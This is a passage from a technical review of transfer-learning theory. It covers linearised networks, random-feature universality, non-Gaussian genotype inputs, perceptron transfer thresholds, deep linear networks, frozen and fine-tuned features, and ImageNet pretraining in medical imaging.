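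Other methods need more than fitted coefficients or make stronger assumptions about the sources. The method in *When to Transfer* (2025) needs the source data, because it fits one ridge regression to the target data and selected source examples, up to a budget fixed in advance. Singh and Diggavi (2025), in *Representation Transfer Learning via Multiple Pre-Trained Models for Linear Regression*, assume that the tasks share a structure in which a few combinations of features carry the signal. They merge the combinations learned by the source models and use part of the target data to fit the target task with only those combinations. They then run gradient descent from that fit on the remaining target data. Their source tasks have more examples than parameters, so the source models have no shrinkage to correct.

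## Tests beyond the assumptions: other data, random features and neural networks, 2019 to 2026

Nearly all the formulas so far assume that the outcome is a linear function of the features and the features are Gaussian, or at least linear combinations of independent random variables. Gene readings may violate either assumption, and neural networks learn their own features. Several groups have relaxed the assumptions one at a time.

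### From a neural network to a linear model

Hastie and colleagues connect neural networks to linear regression in two steps. The first is linearisation. A network computes a function f(z; θ) of an input z and a long vector of weights θ, and training starts from random weights θ₀. In a very large network, training may change the weights only slightly, by a vector β. If the output is close to zero at the start, it is then approximately

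f(z; θ₀ + β) ≈ ∇f(z; θ₀)ᵀβ,

where the gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. This is a linear regression with coefficients β and features x = ∇f(z; θ₀). The features can depend on z in a nonlinear way, so the model can still fit curved functions. Training starts at β = 0, so gradient descent on the linearised model leads to the minimum-norm interpolator.

A model with one weight shows when the linear approximation is accurate. Let f = s(w² − 1)z, starting at w = 1, and suppose the target is z. The linear approximation is 2s(w − 1)z, which equals z when w = 1 + 1/(2s). With s = 1, the true model outputs 1.25z at this weight, an error of 25%. With s = 100, it outputs 1.0025z. The weight moves less when s is larger, so the curvature matters less. Chizat and Bach proved, under technical conditions, that an overparameterised network can always be scaled so that the linear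 approximation is as accurate as desired. Researchers call this regime lazy training.

The second step is universality, the hypothesis that replacing the real features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance does not change the risk in large problems. Under this hypothesis, the formulas for correlated features apply to the linearised network, and any part of the outcome that is not linear in the features acts as extra noise.

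Fine-tuning fits this scheme if the weights barely move in either round of training. Training on the source data moves them to θ₀ + β̂_S, and training on the target data then moves them to the nearest exact fit, as in the linear method. The random weights θ₀ determine the features, so the source task can improve the coefficients but not the features. Networks usually learn both together, and Hastie and colleagues warn that learning the features could significantly change how an interpolator behaves.

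### Random features

Hastie and colleagues proved universality in one case. Each example has d independent Gaussian inputs z, and a layer of random weights W turns them into p features φ(Wz), where φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The outcome is linear in these features plus noise. They assume that φ has no linear part, meaning that φ(G) is uncorrelated with G for a standard normal variable G. With φ(G) scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the limiting risk, averaged over coefficient vectors pointing in random directions, is the same as for isotropic features.

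The result is surprising because the features depend heavily on one another. With 100 inputs and 600 features, each example contains only 100 independent numbers, and if φ is quadratic, the first 200 features determine the other 400. But the features are almost uncorrelated. The weight vectors of two features typically have an inner product of about 0.1, and since φ has no linear part, the correlation between the features is roughly the square of that, or 0.01. The theorem implies that these correlations are too weak to affect the limiting risk. In the worked example, 100 target examples with 600 such features would again give a risk of about 4.37, whether the features came from 100 inputs or 500.

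Simulations with 200 examples and between 100 and 400 inputs agreed closely with the formula. They used the absolute value function, shifted and scaled to meet the conditions. The ReLU function max(t, 0), which is common in neural networks, does not meet them because it has a linear part. Mei and Montanari later worked out the risk for a general nonlinear φ.

### Genotypes and other non-Gaussian inputs

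Song and colleagues proved universality for transfer with the pooled interpolator when the two tasks have different coefficients but the same input covariance. Their risk formula, first derived for Gaussian features, also holds for inputs of the form Σ^{1/2}z, where the entries of z are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and finite moments of every order. The proof gradually changes the inputs into Gaussian ones and bounds the resulting change in risk. The theorem requires the entries of z to be independent, so it does not cover 600 features computed from 100 inputs.

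Simulations to test the formula used 600 features, 100 target examples and a range of source sizes. One set of inputs consisted of random signs. Another imitated genotypes, with 0, 1 or 2 copies of a gene variant at each position. The third came from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values so often that its fourth moment is infinite. This violates the theorem's assumptions, but the simulated risks matched the Gaussian predictions for all three sets of inputs.

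For more realistic inputs, the researchers took 600 single-letter DNA variants from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalogue of human genetic variation. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which captures the dependence between neighbouring variants, and drew new genotypes from it. These inputs also fall outside the theorem, because removing the correlations between variants does not make them independent. The risks still followed the Gaussian curves closely as the number of target examples, the SSR and the SNR varied.

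This is good evidence that the shape of the input distribution matters little for pooling. It is weaker evidence about real transfer between diseases, because the outcomes were simulated from a linear model, with coefficients and shifts in random directions. The source and target genotypes also came from the same fitted model, whereas groups of patients with different ancestry can have different correlation patterns.

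### A nonlinear output

Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, kept the Gaussian features but generated the outputs as y = φ(xᵀβ) for a fixed function φ. Choosing φ(t) = max(t, 0) gives nonlinear regression, and the sign function gives binary classification. They derived the limiting error for any convex loss, both for copying a random share of the source weights and for penalising distance from the source model.

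Suppose that both true coefficient vectors have length 1 and that ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, so that the SSR is 2(1 − ρ). Least squares can learn only the linear part of the output, aβ, where a is the average of zφ(z) over a standard normal z. The rest has variance v = E[φ(z)²] − a² and acts as noise. With more examples than features in both tasks and no penalty, the threshold that Dhifallah and Lu prove can be rearranged to say that copying helps when

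2a²(1 − ρ) + v·p/(n_S − p) < v·p/(n_T − p).

This is the condition from linear regression for the source model to beat a model fitted to the target data, where v is the noise variance. At the threshold, the best share of weights to copy jumps from none to all. If the target has more examples than the source, copying never helps, however similar the tasks are.

For φ(t) = max(t, 0), a is 1/2 and v is 1/4. With 600 features and 2,400 source examples, copying helps only if the cosine is above 0.17 with 900 target examples, 0.67 with 1,200 and 0.92 with 1,800. Classification with 1,200 target examples needs a higher cosine. By a second formula of Dhifallah and Lu, copying at least some of the weights is guaranteed to help when the cosine is above 0.85.

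The overparameterised case has no such simple formula, so they solved the general equations numerically for regression with half as many target examples as features, 1.5 source examples per feature and a small ridge penalty. The best share of the source model to copy again jumped from none to all, and simulations with 2,500 features agreed. In the linear worked example, copying the whole source model also gave a much lower risk than copying a random half.

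The advantage of a distance penalty over partial copying also holds outside the theory's assumptions. In a regression test with a cosine of 0.75 between the tasks, the penalty gave a lower error than copying half the weights at every target size. As the cosine varied, copying everything was best when the tasks were nearly identical, the penalty was best at moderate similarity, and ignoring the source was best when the tasks had little in common. The penalty's strength was fixed in these tests. With a tuned strength, it could not do worse than copying everything, because it approaches full copying as the strength grows.

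### Learning which combinations of inputs matter

Neither of these models learns features, but deep linear networks do in a simple sense. They multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear function in between, so their hidden layers must learn which combinations of inputs matter. In *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning in deep linear networks*, Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) trained one such network on two tasks at once, with shared inputs and a separate set of outputs for each task. They stopped training at the best time for each task, then compared the network's error on one task with that of a network trained on that task alone.

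In the simplest case, each task depends on a single combination of the inputs. Whether joint training helps then depends on each task's signal-to-noise ratio and on how well the two combinations align, but not on how the network must turn each combination into outputs.

According to their formulas, the network can learn a combination from the training data only if the combination's signal strength exceeds the fourth root of the ratio of outputs to inputs. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs per task, this threshold is 0.84 for one task and 1 for two tasks together, which have 100 outputs. Two tasks of strength 0.8 that use the same combination have a joint strength of √(0.8² + 0.8²), or 1.13. The network can therefore learn the combination from both tasks together but not from either alone. If the tasks use perpendicular combinations, their strengths do not add up. A task of strength 0.9, which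 the network could have learned alone, then falls below the joint threshold, so the network cannot learn it when trained on both.

In Lampinen and Ganguli's analysis, a task with a very strong signal gains almost nothing from a second task, and loses a little unless the two are very well aligned. Yang and colleagues found the same for pooling when the target has more examples than features, where less noise leaves less variance for the source data to remove. That regime is the right comparison because Lampinen and Ganguli use as many training inputs as the network has input units, all perpendicular and of equal length. These inputs cover every direction equally well, so no direction can produce a peak at the interpolation threshold. The analysis therefore supports the linear findings on noise and alignment but is no test of those on double descent. In simulations, joint training helped and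 hurt nonlinear networks in a similar way.

### Freezing and fine-tuning learned features

Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2021), in *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, studied a setup closer to ordinary practice. They trained a network with one hidden layer on a source task, then froze that layer and retrained the output weights on the target task. They compared this network with one that had a random frozen layer, one trained from scratch on the target data, and one in which they retrained the output weights and then fine-tuned all the weights.

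Their synthetic tasks start from a small number of hidden Gaussian variables. Fixed random patterns turn these variables into an input of 1,000 numbers, and a linear rule on the same variables assigns one of two labels. The target task may replace some of the patterns, add noise to them, change the labelling rule, or use more or fewer hidden variables.

Once the hidden layer is frozen, the output weights solve a logistic regression on fixed features. Gerace and colleagues therefore assumed universality and replaced the learned features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance. They then calculated the error with the replica method, a technique from physics that is not fully rigorous. The predictions matched simulations of networks with 500 hidden units. Universality seems to hold for learned features as well as random ones, even where linearisation around random weights does not apply. The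 theory cannot predict which features the source task will produce, so the researchers had to train the first layer numerically and measure their covariance.

They also ran the comparison on handwritten letters. The source task separated A, B, E and L from C, H, J and S, with 25,600 images, and the target task replaced E by F and J by I. With few target images, the frozen source features beat training from scratch by up to 15%. With more images, training from scratch overtook them. The source features always beat the random ones.

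#### Peaks in the error

The networks with a frozen layer had an error peak where the output weights could only just separate the two classes, which is the classification counterpart of the interpolation threshold. In linear regression, the position of the target's peak depends only on the numbers of free coefficients and target examples. Here it also depended on the source. The source features made the classes easier to separate, so the peak came at a larger number of target images than with random features.

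Fine-tuning the whole network did not remove the peak, although a network trained from scratch had none. Gerace and colleagues explain that fine-tuning starts from the output weights of the frozen network, which can be very large near the peak, whereas training from scratch starts from small weights. Linear fine-tuning similarly keeps the errors of its starting point wherever the target data do not correct them. Here, though, the starting point had already been fitted to the target data, so the peak came from the target task and was not inherited from the source. The experiment was poorly suited to showing an inherited peak because the researchers stopped the source training early, which usually suppresses a peak at the source's own threshold. They also used almost no ridge penalty and expect a well-chosen one to shrink or remove the peak they saw.

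#### Negative transfer and fine-tuning

In the synthetic tasks, transfer helped most when there was little target data and the tasks were closely related. Source features from a sufficiently unrelated task did worse than random ones, an example of negative transfer caused by dissimilarity. The linear theory also predicts negative transfer between identical tasks when the source model is close to its interpolation threshold, but these experiments did not vary the source size to test this.

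Fine-tuning beat freezing when the tasks were less similar and the target data plentiful. With few target examples, it overfitted and raised the error. This partly agrees with Ju and colleagues' linear comparison of frozen and trainable coefficients, where freezing does better only if the copied coefficients are very accurate. But the synthetic labels contain no noise, and fine-tuning a noise-free linear model with isotropic features never raises its risk. The linear theory can therefore explain the overfitting only if the part of the labels that the network cannot represent is treated as noise.

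Linear regression also wrongly predicts which task makes the better source. Gerace and colleagues transferred between a hard task, sorting all the letters into two groups, and an easy one that used only some of the letters. The source features improved on the alternatives by about 10% when the source task was hard and about 5% when it was easy. Synthetic tasks with 400 and 100 hidden variables gave a similar result.

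Suppose instead that the two tasks were linear regressions with one coefficient of equal size for each hidden variable. The squared length of the shift would be 300 units in both directions, but the SSR would be 0.75 with the hard task as the target and 3 with the easy one, so the linear rules would favour transfer from easy to hard. The network favours the opposite direction because it transfers features, and its output weights can be set to exclude those the target does not need. Linear regression transfers the coefficients themselves, so the target data must correct every unneeded one.

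### Pretrained networks in medical imaging

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, tested the common practice in medical imaging of starting from a large network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. On two large medical imaging tasks, pretraining gave little benefit, and small, simple networks performed about as well as the standard large ones. The researchers attributed some of the differences that pretraining made to the large networks' excess parameters, not to sophisticated reuse of features.

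Later evidence is also mixed. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) reviews earlier work and reports that networks pretrained on ImageNet have done well on colour medical images, but that the benefits are inconsistent across medicine, particularly for grey-scale images, which look less like photographs. Gerace and colleagues mention a study of CT head scans in which transfer from ImageNet hurt performance. Its researchers blamed the difference between the datasets.

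In linear theory, the benefit of a source task can be small for two reasons. The target may have so much data that little error remains to remove, or the source may be too different to help. A comparison on large datasets cannot distinguish between these. Repeating it with progressively fewer target images could, because the benefit of a relevant source should grow as the target data shrink, as it did with the handwritten letters.

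Raghu and colleagues also found that the scale of pretrained weights can help, independently of the features they encode. Linear regression has no counterpart to this benefit, because the starting point matters only as a guess at the coefficients, and a random vector with the right norm would be a worse guess than zero.
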